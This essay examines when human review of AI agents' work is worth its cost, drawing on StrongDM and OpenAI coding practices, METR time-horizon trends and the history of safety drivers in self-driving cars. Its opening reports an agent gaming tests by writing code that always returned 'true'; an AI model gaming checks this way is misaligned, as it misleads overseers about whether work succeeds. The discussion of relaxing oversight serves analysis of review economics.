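A small team at StrongDM, which sells access-control software, forbids people to write or review code. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) reports that ordinary tests were inadequate early on because the agent took shortcuts, such as writing code that always returned "true". The team therefore wrote scenarios, each describing a user's task from start to finish, and often stored them outside the codebase. A model judges what fraction of the runs through these scenarios would probably satisfy the user.

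The team also built copies of the outside services its software depends on, such as Slack and Google Docs. Agents can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these copies, including failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services.

These checks are expensive. McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on tokens (the units AI companies bill by), or about $250,000 over a working year. He doesn't report a fault rate, so his account shows that a team can work this way but not that it saves money. Willison (2026) saw a demonstration and also describes the method in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, but a demonstration can't establish how often the software fails.

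An OpenAI team made human review optional for an internal product. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, reports that agents wrote about a million lines of code in five months, across roughly 1,500 pull requests, and that other agents did almost all the reviewing. The average pull request therefore added about 670 lines, and each engineer was responsible for 3.5 a day. At an assumed 300 lines an hour, each engineer would have needed nearly eight hours a day to read them all.

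Lopopolo justifies the policy by saying that mistakes are easy to correct, while waiting holds up a lot of work. This is the break-even rule applied to a case where each fault does little harm and checking slows work considerably. The product was an internal beta with hundreds of users, and Lopopolo says the same policy would be irresponsible where agents produce less code.

For a while, though, the team's engineers still had to spend every Friday cleaning up poor code. Later they wrote their standards into automated rules. Agents now look for violations and propose fixes, most of which a person can review in under a minute. Nobody yet knows whether such a codebase stays coherent over several years.

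### Customer support, legal drafting and medical coding

In some fields, checking the work takes almost as long as doing it. The ratings below are rough judgements, and the last column follows from the break-even rule.

| Work | Loss from an error | Cost of a check, relative to the work | Predicted arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal software | low, because repairs are easy | moderate | little review before use |
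| Changes to production systems | high | moderate | review |
| Customer-support chats | usually low | high | no review of each reply; people take difficult cases |
| Legal drafting | high | low for citations, high for omissions | review |
| Medical coding (turning patient records into billing codes) | moderate | high | spot checks; people take unclear records |

A firm can need people in customer support without needing them to review AI replies. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 support agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again to answer customers directly, so that customers could always reach a person. Having people review the AI's replies instead would save little work, because a reviewer would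 have to read the customer's whole problem, which is most of the work of answering it.

A firm is still liable for replies that nobody checks. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars after its chatbot misdescribed the rules for bereavement fares. If a check cost two dollars and caught every such error, checking would save money only if more than one chat in 400 contained such an error. An airline might reasonably leave most chats unreviewed and instead correct the chatbot's information about fares.

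Legal drafting has high stakes, but some errors are quick to check for. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Looking up a citation takes minutes, so this check is worthwhile at almost any error rate, and it is easy to automate. A missing precedent is much harder to spot, and searching for one properly means repeating much of the original research.

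To check a medical code, a coder has to read the record, which is most of the job. The likely alternative to full review is for software to code routine records and pass unclear ones to a person, while auditors check a sample of the records the software coded. The quality of the sorting would then matter more than the length of the records.

### Is review what holds up releases?

If human review were the main constraint on software, agents should increase the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found this pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared how their output changed. The table gives the estimated combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside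 a developer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure | Output after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits, a measure of coding activity, rose by 180%, while releases rose by 30%. These estimates come from observed behaviour, so developers who adopted a tool because they were about to start a busy project could distort them, but the researchers found no sign of diverging trends before adoption.

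The increase shrinks most between lines of code and commits, before a colleague would normally review anything. Some of that drop may reflect longer code rather than more useful code. Between pull requests and releases, the increase falls from 2.5 times to 1.3 times. Review happens at this stage, but so do testing, coordination and decisions about what to release. A team can also put more changes into each release, so the number of releases may understate its output.

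Demirer, Musolff and Yang explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines AI output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one input is a poor replacement for the other. If both inputs carry equal weight (an assumption for this example), output is

Y = (½·A^(−3) + ½·H^(−3))^(−1/3)

Here A is the AI's output and H is human effort, both starting at 1. Raising A to 2.5 increases Y by 23%, and an unlimited A would increase it by only 26%. If H also rises to 2, Y more than doubles from its starting value. Human effort is therefore very valuable in this model, but H covers every kind of human work at that stage, so the estimate doesn't show the value of review separately.

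The OpenAI team had largely removed human code review, and its bottleneck became people's capacity to test the product. Demand could be another limit. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found more new apps in three of four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four. Faster review would not help an app that nobody wants. Review is probably one of several constraints, and its importance varies from team to team.

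### Does review pay, or do law and habit keep it in place?

A firm might keep a reviewer because she saves money, because the law or a contract requires her, or because nobody has reconsidered the arrangement. Only the first reason supports the hypothesis about the band, and a firm's observed behaviour often fits more than one.

The evidence that human review is worthwhile is strongest where firms vary it with the stakes. OpenAI's team made review optional for an internal beta. Anthropic turned on automatic approval by default for individuals and small teams, with software that blocks risky actions, but still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Both policies match the break-even rule but not a rule based on the agent's horizons, because the same agent gets different treatment on tasks of the same length depending on how much harm a mistake would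 do.

Legal duties can keep human review in place no matter how reliable agents become. A lawyer who signs a court filing in the United States certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry into it, even if software wrote it. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that existing legal frameworks assume somebody looked at the work, and that StrongDM's method makes it hard to trace a fault to a responsible person.

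Liability gives a firm a financial reason to check work if it expects to pay damages for the faults it misses. Insurance can weaken that reason by paying for the losses, or strengthen it if the insurer refuses to cover unreviewed work. A requirement that a person approve every result, however, applies even when the check costs more than all the faults it could prevent.

Habit also affects how closely people supervise agents. In Anthropic's data, the longest stretches of independent work nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. They grew steadily, without jumps when new models came out, which suggests that part of the increase came from users' growing trust. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, so increasing reliability probably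 contributed too. People at OpenAI still intervened in more than half of their agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

Habits can just as easily lead people to review too little. A project may skip review because its early agent changes happened to be good. In the open-source data, projects ended up reviewing agents' changes at the same rate as people's. That could mean both deserve equal scrutiny, or that projects apply one rule to everything without comparing the costs.

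A firm can test whether review is worth its cost by skipping it for a random sample of low-stakes jobs and comparing the later cost of faults with that of reviewed jobs. If 10% of unreviewed jobs and 5% of reviewed ones cause problems, the firm would need about 430 jobs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large engineering department could collect that many in weeks, but a law firm with 50 filings a year could not.

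## How does the range of tasks worth reviewing move as horizons grow?

If the 50% and high-reliability horizons double at the same rate, the band of tasks worth reviewing moves to longer tasks without shrinking, and a task of any given length stays in it for about a year. For Claude Opus 4.6, the band ran from about 1.2 to 12 hours. One doubling would shift it to 2.4 to 24 hours, making it twice as wide in hours, though its upper end would still be ten times its lower end.

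### How long a task stays in the band

A task enters the band when the 50% horizon reaches its length and leaves when the 80% horizon does. If the 50% horizon is R times the 80% horizon and both double every D months, the task stays in the band for

log2(R) × D months

If horizons double every four months, which is close to METR's recent trend, a fivefold gap equals about 9 months of growth and a tenfold gap about 13 months, regardless of task length.

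*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extrapolates METR's 50% and 80% horizons separately, by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each and extending it to a working day, week, month and year. The table below uses the same milestones with a simpler calculation, which starts from Opus 4.6's horizons in February 2026 and doubles both every four months.

| Task length | 50% horizon reaches it | 80% horizon reaches it |
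|---|---|---|
| 8 hours (a day) | before February 2026 | January 2027 |
| 40 hours (a week) | September 2026 | October 2027 |
| 167 hours (a month) | May 2027 | June 2028 |
| 2,000 hours (a year) | July 2028 | August 2029 |

These dates hold only if the trend continues. Claude Mythos Preview was already ahead of this schedule in spring 2026. If the projection started from its 80% horizon of three to four hours, the dates in the last column would be about four or five months earlier.

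If its break-even success rates stay fixed, the review range moves at the same pace as the band, but a task can spend much more or less time in it than in the band. In the worked example, a good reviewer was worth paying on tasks of 14 minutes to 12 hours, and a task would take about 23 months to pass through that range. With a reviewer who catches half the faults and costs 27, the range was only 53 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes, and a task would pass through it in six or seven months. A firm that took half a year to set up review for one kind of job might therefore finish just as review stopped being worth paying for.

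A firm's records of an agent's success also go out of date as horizons grow. On a logistic curve with a slope of 0.6, each doubling of the horizons multiplies the odds of success on a given job by about 1.5. If horizons double every four months, the odds are multiplied by about 3.5 in a year. An 80% success rate would then rise to 93%, just above the 91% at which the good reviewer stopped being worth her cost, while a 50% success rate would rise to 78%, where she would still be needed.

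### The wait for 99%

Many jobs need a success rate well above 80%, and how long agents will take to reach it depends heavily on which curve describes their failures. The table shows how long after the 50% horizon reaches a task's length agents would reach each success rate on that task, again assuming the horizon doubles every four months.

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Logistic curve with a tenfold gap |
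|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6½ months | 13 months |
| 95% | 15 months | 28 months |
| 99% | 24 months | 44 months |

Ord made this kind of calculation in 2025, when he still favoured a constant failure rate and METR's doubling time was seven months. At that pace, the wait for 99% would be about 43 months. Under a constant failure rate, each further "nine" of reliability, such as from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by ten. That adds 13 months to the wait at the current pace, compared with 22 months on the logistic curve.

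In a 2026 preprint that Zhao summarizes, Mahendrakar argues that a constant failure rate, a chain of separate steps and METR's logistic curve describe the same data at different levels, so METR's curve could fit a mixture of easy and hard tasks even if each task had a constant failure rate.

The choice of curve hardly affects the 50% trend, because every curve has to pass close to the same results in the middle of the data. At 99%, the two curves differ thirtyfold, which is almost five doublings, so their waits differ by 20 months. Neither wait applies to an agent that fails more than 1% of tasks at every length.

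Mahendrakar recommends that evaluators run each task repeatedly and publish how success rates vary across tasks. A firm that needed 99% reliability could then look for kinds of work that the AI completed every time, without relying on the far end of a fitted curve.

### How much work lies in the band?

A band that covers more hours doesn't necessarily contain more tasks, because long tasks are rarer than short ones. Suppose a firm's tasks have a median length of one hour and follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that the logarithms of their lengths form a bell curve. With a standard deviation of 0.7 in base-10 logarithms, about two-thirds of the tasks take between 12 minutes and 5 hours. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how differently the number of tasks in a band and the number of hours it covers can change.

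| Doublings | Band | Tasks in the band | Working hours in the band | Working hours beyond the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 to 12 h | 39% | 41% | 53% |
| 1 | 2.4 to 24 h | 27% | 50% | 36% |
| 2 | 4.8 to 48 h | 16% | 52% | 21% |
| 3 | 9.6 to 96 h | 8% | 47% | 11% |
| 4 | 19 to 192 h | 3% | 36% | 5% |

After three doublings, or about a year, the share of tasks in the band has fallen by four-fifths, but those tasks contain slightly more of the firm's working hours than at the start. This is possible because a few big jobs account for much of the work, with half of all hours in tasks longer than 13 hours. If checking time grows in proportion to the length of the job, reviewers would be about as busy as before, but with far fewer and larger jobs. People who do the work beyond the band themselves would see a bigger change, since that work falls from 53% of the hours to 11%.

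The band would empty sooner at a firm with few long projects. The illustration also keeps the mix of tasks fixed, but people tend to give agents longer jobs as the agents improve, and a firm might take on projects that used to cost too much. Both would keep more work in the band than the table shows.

### How fast are the horizons growing?

Doubling times vary with the tasks and the period. The table below combines several estimates with the gap that goes with each.

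| Estimate | Doubling time | Gap | Time in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 50% horizon since 2023, original suite | 165 days | tenfold | 18 months |
| METR, 50% horizon since 2023, expanded suite | 131 days | tenfold | 14 months |
| METR, 50% horizon, 2025 models only | about 3 months | tenfold | 10 months |
| Liu and colleagues, 80% horizon | 6 to 7 months | threefold | 10 to 11 months |

The 2025 figure comes from *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the expanded suite. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on that suite, partly because some older ones were no longer available. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth.

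Liu and colleagues tracked the best model in each two-month period. They found slower growth than METR's recent trend but a narrower gap between the 50% and high-reliability horizons, so a task would take about as long to get from one horizon to the other as it would on METR's figures. Both horizons double about every six months in their data, which supports the assumption that the two grow at similar rates.

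Errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take people affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data without treating those figures as exact. It allowed for failed attempts by people, tasks that only a few people had tried, and tasks that no one had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

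The horizons were less stable. Counting people's failed attempts lengthened them by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two testers would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. With horizons doubling every four months, such an error would shift the date when a task enters the band by about five months, but it wouldn't change how long the task stays there.

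Errors that grow with task length are more serious because they distort the growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's stronger testers had done the harder tasks. If they had, their speed would make long tasks look shorter than they are, and the true horizons would be growing faster than METR's chart shows. Mistakes in the analysis can also distort the growth rate. When METR corrected its regularization in March 2026, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20% and those of older models by less, which slightly lowered the growth rate.

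### Has the ratio stayed the same?

METR's published 50% and 80% horizons moved further apart during 2025 and early 2026, but the evidence that the actual gap was widening is weak. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives OpenAI's o3 a 50% horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes and an 80% horizon of 20 minutes, a ratio of 4.6. Ten months later, the ratio for Opus 4.6 was about 10. Over those months, the 50% horizon doubled about every three months and the 80% horizon about every five.

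People discussing *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the 50% and 80% horizons no longer moved together. One commenter thought the 80% horizon had stagnated after GPT-4, grown rapidly as companies scaled up reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful results), then returned to its earlier slope after o3. Another suggested that noise had inflated the recent 50% horizons, and someone replied that some METR staff agreed.

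The uncertainty is large enough for that. If Opus 4.6's 80% horizon were exactly 70 minutes, Lee's interval for its 50% horizon would allow any ratio between the two from 4 to 57. *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed*, a comment apparently about Opus 4.5, also attributes that model's unusual pair of horizons to chance.

With Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon then mostly caught up. It is 9 to 12 times o3's, which implies a doubling every three to four months between the two models. METR could give only a lower limit for Mythos Preview's 50% horizon, so the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon may have shrunk, or both horizons may have jumped together.

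The ratio could also change because Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises as task length goes from 2 to 30 minutes. An agent whose 80% horizon is in that range and whose 50% horizon is beyond it would tend to have a wide gap. The gap would narrow once both horizons were past 30 minutes, even if the agent's ability kept rising at a steady rate.

If the rates differ, the 80% horizon's doubling time determines how long a task stays in the band. If the gap between the two horizons is tenfold when a task enters, the task would leave after 10 months if the 80% horizon doubled every three months, and after 20 months if it doubled every six.

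### The case for a moving band

METR's forecast is the simplest. It predicts that horizons at every level of reliability will follow a similar trend, but does not specify how fast they will grow. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss fitted four models of progress to METR's data. All four fitted about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts were very different.

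*METR Time Horizons* forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It argues that companies have been scaling up reinforcement learning from a small base and can't keep multiplying it as quickly once it takes up a sizeable share of their computing budgets. Time horizons may then go back to doubling every seven months. At that rate, a task would take 23 months to cross a tenfold band.

Other evidence suggests an acceleration. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports METR's finding that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.) METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending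 and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up.

If the doubling time fell from four months to two, a task would cross a tenfold band in under seven months. But METR's finding rests largely on test scores for Anthropic's models, and those scores started rising faster around October 2025, so the recent four-month trend may already include part of the acceleration. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of what it redacted had several plausible interpretations.

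Forecasts of the 80% horizon have a short record. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, included a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the last. A commenter in tdo's thread took that curve to predict an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, and thought GPT-5's 25 minutes was strong evidence against it. Mythos Preview reached three to four hours in spring 2026, so the curve was a few months too early.

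Reviewers may not be able to handle much longer tasks. If a check still took 27% as long as the work, a 96-hour job would need 26 hours of review. The experiments with code also suggest that reviewers find a smaller share of the faults in longer work. The maximum length of task worth reviewing would then grow more slowly than the 50% horizon, and firms would have to split longer jobs up or leave them to people.

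### The case for a closing band

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares agents with METR's human testers and argues that reliability is catching up quickly. It measures the longest task on which an agent is at least as reliable as a person. That length doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. On this measure, agents would reach human-level horizons in about 2026 or 2027, though the post stresses the uncertainty.

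The testers' success falls more slowly with task length than the agents' does, so agents are more reliable on short tasks and people on long ones. The new measure is the point where the two success curves cross. When the curves have similar slopes, a small improvement in the agent moves that point a long way, so the faster doubling doesn't mean that the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is closing.

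Suppose the agent's curve has a slope of 0.8 and the human curve a slope of 0.58 (values chosen for illustration). Each doubling of the agent's 50% horizon then moves the point where the curves cross by 0.8/(0.8 − 0.58), or about 3.6 doublings. If the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months, the crossing point would double every 1.9 months, with no change in the ratio between the agent's 50% and high-reliability horizons. METR's pay scheme also encouraged its testers to give up early, which makes people easier to overtake.

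The gap would close if agents improved more at short tasks than at long ones. Marcus attributes much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters and automated verification. These tools might help agents catch mistakes on tasks they can otherwise do, which would raise success rates on tasks shorter than the 50% horizon. Even so, if the 80% horizon doubled every three months and the 50% horizon every four, a tenfold gap would take more than three years to close.

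### The case for a band that lasts longer in real work

Naam argues that AI performance on real work is falling further behind performance on benchmarks. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. In the *AI 2027* scenario, agents could already complete tasks of several months by now. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate a horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful models available, compared with Naam's figure of 16 minutes for OpenAI.

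The estimated growth of the workplace 80% horizon depends partly on the slope assumed for the success curve. In the crude estimates from OpenAI's success rates on longer tasks, the 50% horizon doubled every five months between March and October, while the 80% horizon rose only from 13 to 16 minutes. With the slope held at 0.8 in both months, the same success rates imply that the 80% horizon grew from about 6 to 26 minutes, doubling every three to four months. A two-hour job that has just entered OpenAI's band might therefore leave it in about a year at the faster rate, or in roughly six years at the slower one. Naam's comparison covers only four months, and OpenAI's researchers may have changed what they delegated during that time.

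The way companies train models is a stronger reason to expect some work to need review for longer. As Newsroom America notes, reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to use when success is hard to define or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Agents would improve fastest on jobs where an automated check could replace the reviewer. Jobs that depend on human judgement would cross the band more slowly, and some have not entered it yet, such as designing evaluations that METR's staff would find useful.

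## What happened to safety drivers and remote operators in autonomous vehicles?

Google began testing self-driving cars in 2009, and Waymo, which grew out of that project, opened driverless rides to the public in 2020. For at least five years before that, the cars could complete almost any ordinary trip without help, but the company still paid people to sit behind the wheel. Waymo's driverless taxis now rely on a much smaller number of remote staff.

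### From test drives to empty driver's seats

A safety driver sits in the driver's seat of a self-driving car and takes over when something goes wrong. California makes companies that test this way report their disengagements, the occasions when the driver took over or the software handed back control. Google and later Waymo reported these figures to the state:

| Period | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
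|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | 424,000 | 341 | 1,200 |
| 2017 | 353,000 | 63 | 5,600 |
| 2019 | 1,454,000 | 110 | 13,200 |
| 2020 | 629,000 | 21 | 29,900 |
| 2021 | 2,326,000 | 292 | 8,000 |

At the 2014–15 rate, a five-mile ride had about a 99.6% chance of finishing without a disengagement. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* converts the distance between disengagements into time horizons for Tesla's driver-assistance software, assuming a constant failure rate and 30 mph in cities. The same conversion gives Google's cars a 50% horizon of about 29 hours and an 80% horizon of about 9 hours in 2015. Almost all car journeys were therefore shorter than the 80% horizon at least five years before the public could ride without a driver.

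A 99.6% success rate is still too low for a taxi service. Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week by February 2026. If one ride in 250 failed, someone would have to take the wheel more than 1,600 times a week.

In 2017, Waymo first drove on public roads near Phoenix with the driver's seat empty. Its driverless service opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund.

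Disengagement rates are a poor measure of progress from one year to the next. Waymo's rate worsened in 2021, probably because it was testing more in San Francisco, where the streets are harder to drive. Companies also differ in what they count. A letter from Senator Edward J. Markey's office mentions a former Waymo remote operator who reportedly described intervening about 30 times a day, although Waymo reported 21 disengagements for all of 2020. The letter doesn't explain the difference, and the two figures may refer to different events.

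### Watching, steering and answering questions

A safety driver who watches the road constantly can brake immediately and stop many mistakes before they cause harm.

A remote driver steers the car over a network. If video takes 250 milliseconds to reach the driver and the command takes another 250 to return, a car at 30 mph travels 22 feet before it can respond, even if the driver reacts instantly. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters from seven companies, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla told the senator that its staff may drive cars remotely at up to 10 mph.

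Remote assistants don't normally drive. When the software needs help with a situation such as a blocked lane, it sends them a question and they reply with advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that the assistants do not continuously monitor the cars and that the software can reject their advice. Waymo told Congress that it had never used remote driving on US roads, although Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) notes that staff could move a stopped car in rare circumstances.

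Remote assistance is much cheaper than a safety driver because nobody has to watch the uneventful miles. But it helps only when the software detects that it needs help. If the software misjudges a situation with high confidence, it won't request help, and the assistant may learn of the mistake only after a crash.

Assistants can also make mistakes. All seven companies told the senator that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after an assistant gave the car incorrect information.

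### What the Uber death shows about attention

In March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path. The driver was looking at her phone until about a second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that the driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash if she had been watching the road.

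The safety driver had spent about a third of the trip looking away from the road. Uber had recently cut the number of employees in each test car from two to one, so nobody else was in the car to notice. The NTSB also criticized the company for supervising its drivers poorly.

People tend to watch less closely when a machine rarely fails, but Uber's experience shows that inattention can set in long before a system becomes reliable. The New York Times reported from company documents that Uber was struggling to average 13 miles between interventions, which is less than half an hour of driving at 30 mph.

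Google had run into the same problem earlier. It lent employees cars that could drive themselves on motorways, and cameras recorded some employees texting, putting on make-up and sleeping. The company then dropped designs that relied on a person to take over, and aimed for cars that needed no driver.

Reviewing finished work is easier than being a safety driver. An engineer can stop halfway through reviewing a file-conversion script and finish after lunch, but a safety driver who looks away for five seconds may miss the only chance to intervene.

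### How many cars can one person oversee?

| Company and date | Form of oversight | Cars per person |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, early test cars | two employees in the car | 0.5 |
| Uber, March 2018 | one safety driver | 1 |
| Tesla, Austin, June 2025 | one monitor in the passenger seat | 1 |
| Cruise, 2023 | remote assistants | 15 to 20 |
| Waymo, February 2026 | remote assistants | about 43 |

Tesla's monitors watched the road and could stop the car. In January 2026, the company began offering some rides in Austin without them.

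Shortly after stopping its driverless service in 2023, General Motors subsidiary Cruise said its cars had received remote help 2% to 4% of the time, or about once every four or five miles. At 4%, one assistant could in theory serve 25 cars. But requests arrive unevenly and a waiting car may block the street, so a company needs spare staff. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive at the time, argued that the rate was already so low that reducing it further would save little.

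Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant. Futurism reports that about half of the assistants are in the Philippines and the rest are in Arizona and Michigan. The ratio overstates each assistant's load because many of the cars are parked or charging. The fleet drives about four million miles a week. If the cars average 15 mph, about 1,600 are moving at any moment, or 23 per assistant.

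If Cruise counted only cars in service, the two companies' ratios were fairly similar, so Waymo's staffing isn't good evidence that its cars need much less help than Cruise's did. Outsiders can't check this directly because all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their remote staff intervene.

Either way, remote assistance takes far less labor than safety drivers. With 70 assistants on duty at all times, they work a combined 11,760 hours a week, or less than two minutes per ride. A safety driver in every moving car would work about 40 minutes per ride, including the time spent driving empty between passengers.

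A safety driver works as many hours as an ordinary taxi driver, so a robotaxi with one saves no labour. Companies paid for them as part of developing the technology, but human oversight made commercial sense only once one person could serve many cars.

### Why the last stretch took so long

Driving software also seems to have improved more slowly than software that writes code. METR estimated that the time horizon of Tesla's system doubled about every 20 months, compared with every two to six months for software, mathematics and science questions. At a constant failure rate, a system that doubles every 20 months takes about ten years to go from 50% to 99% success on a given trip, and another five and a half to reach 99.9%. The Tesla figures are only a rough guide to the pace of driving software, because they come largely from drivers who choose when to use the system and METR thinks Waymo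 is probably far ahead.

Even a system that is safe enough takes a long time to prove it, because fatal crashes are rare. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If R is the chance of completing one mile without a death, the chance of completing n miles without one is R^n. To be confident at level C that the fleet is at least as safe as people, it must drive

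n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

miles without a death. For 95% confidence, that comes to 275 million miles. Kwa's estimate that a 99% horizon requires about 300 tasks uses the same reasoning, with a failure rate of one in a hundred tasks instead of one in 92 million miles.

A real fleet will have some failures, and showing that it is better than people takes longer still:

| Aim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
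|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than people's, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Detect a rate 20% lower than people's, four times in five | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million test miles by 2015. Even if they had been ten times as deadly as human drivers, they would have had an 87% chance of covering that distance without killing anyone.

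*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates use a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula above. The inaccuracy matters more for very safe fleets. For a fleet 80% safer than people, Kalra and Paddock's method for the last row would require only about 177 million miles, less than the 275 million needed by a fleet with no deaths. The approximation is reasonable for the 11 billion miles, because a fleet would have about a hundred deaths over that distance.

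Companies couldn't prove that their cars were safe before releasing them. In *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, Kalra (2017) told Congress that nobody had an accepted method for proving safety in advance, and recommended starting with small deployments and expanding them as evidence accumulated. Waymo's expansion from city to city broadly followed that pattern.

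### What Waymo's crash record shows

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its cars had about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 expected of average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. They had about 183 crashes with any reported injury, 82% fewer than the 1,024 expected of human drivers. These figures count crashes regardless of fault.

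The comparison group includes everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the same counties on the same types of road, excluding motorways. It includes drunk and tired drivers, so the result does not show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver. Waymo weights the human figures towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also adjusts them for unreported injuries, but not for unreported serious injuries.

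IIHS independently compared Waymo's crash rate over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with that of human drivers in the same places and years. It counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Collision Repair Mag gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same reduction as in Waymo's own figures. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than people's in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. No other company publishes its driverless mileage, so these results apply only to Waymo.

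There is still too little evidence about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three over the distance Waymo has driven. Waymo's mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's threshold of 275 million miles, but that threshold applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. In one, in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. Waymo's software has also changed over time, so the early miles are weaker evidence about the current version.

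Waymo's mileage will grow quickly as its fleet expands. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) puts the fleet at about 4,000 cars in October 2026, serving 15 cities and giving more than half a million paid rides a week. If each car drove as far as Waymo's cars did in February, a fleet of 20,000 would cover 11 billion miles in about eight years. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are now driven without a passenger. Those miles also count as safety evidence, because an empty car can still hit someone.

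### The cost of a single failure

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her too. Cruise's software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Remote assistance didn't prevent this because the car moved without waiting for advice.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because, according to the state, Cruise had withheld information about the dragging. The company then stopped its driverless service nationwide. General Motors ended its funding of the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. The consequences might have been less severe if Cruise had been open about the crash.

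Uber also stopped testing after Herzberg's death and sold its self-driving unit in 2020. A single crash can therefore harm a company far beyond the direct damage. Kalra told Congress that some people accept mistakes from human drivers but not from machines. Because of that stricter standard, a company has reason to keep its safety drivers even after its cars match the average human driver.

### How far does the comparison with office work go?

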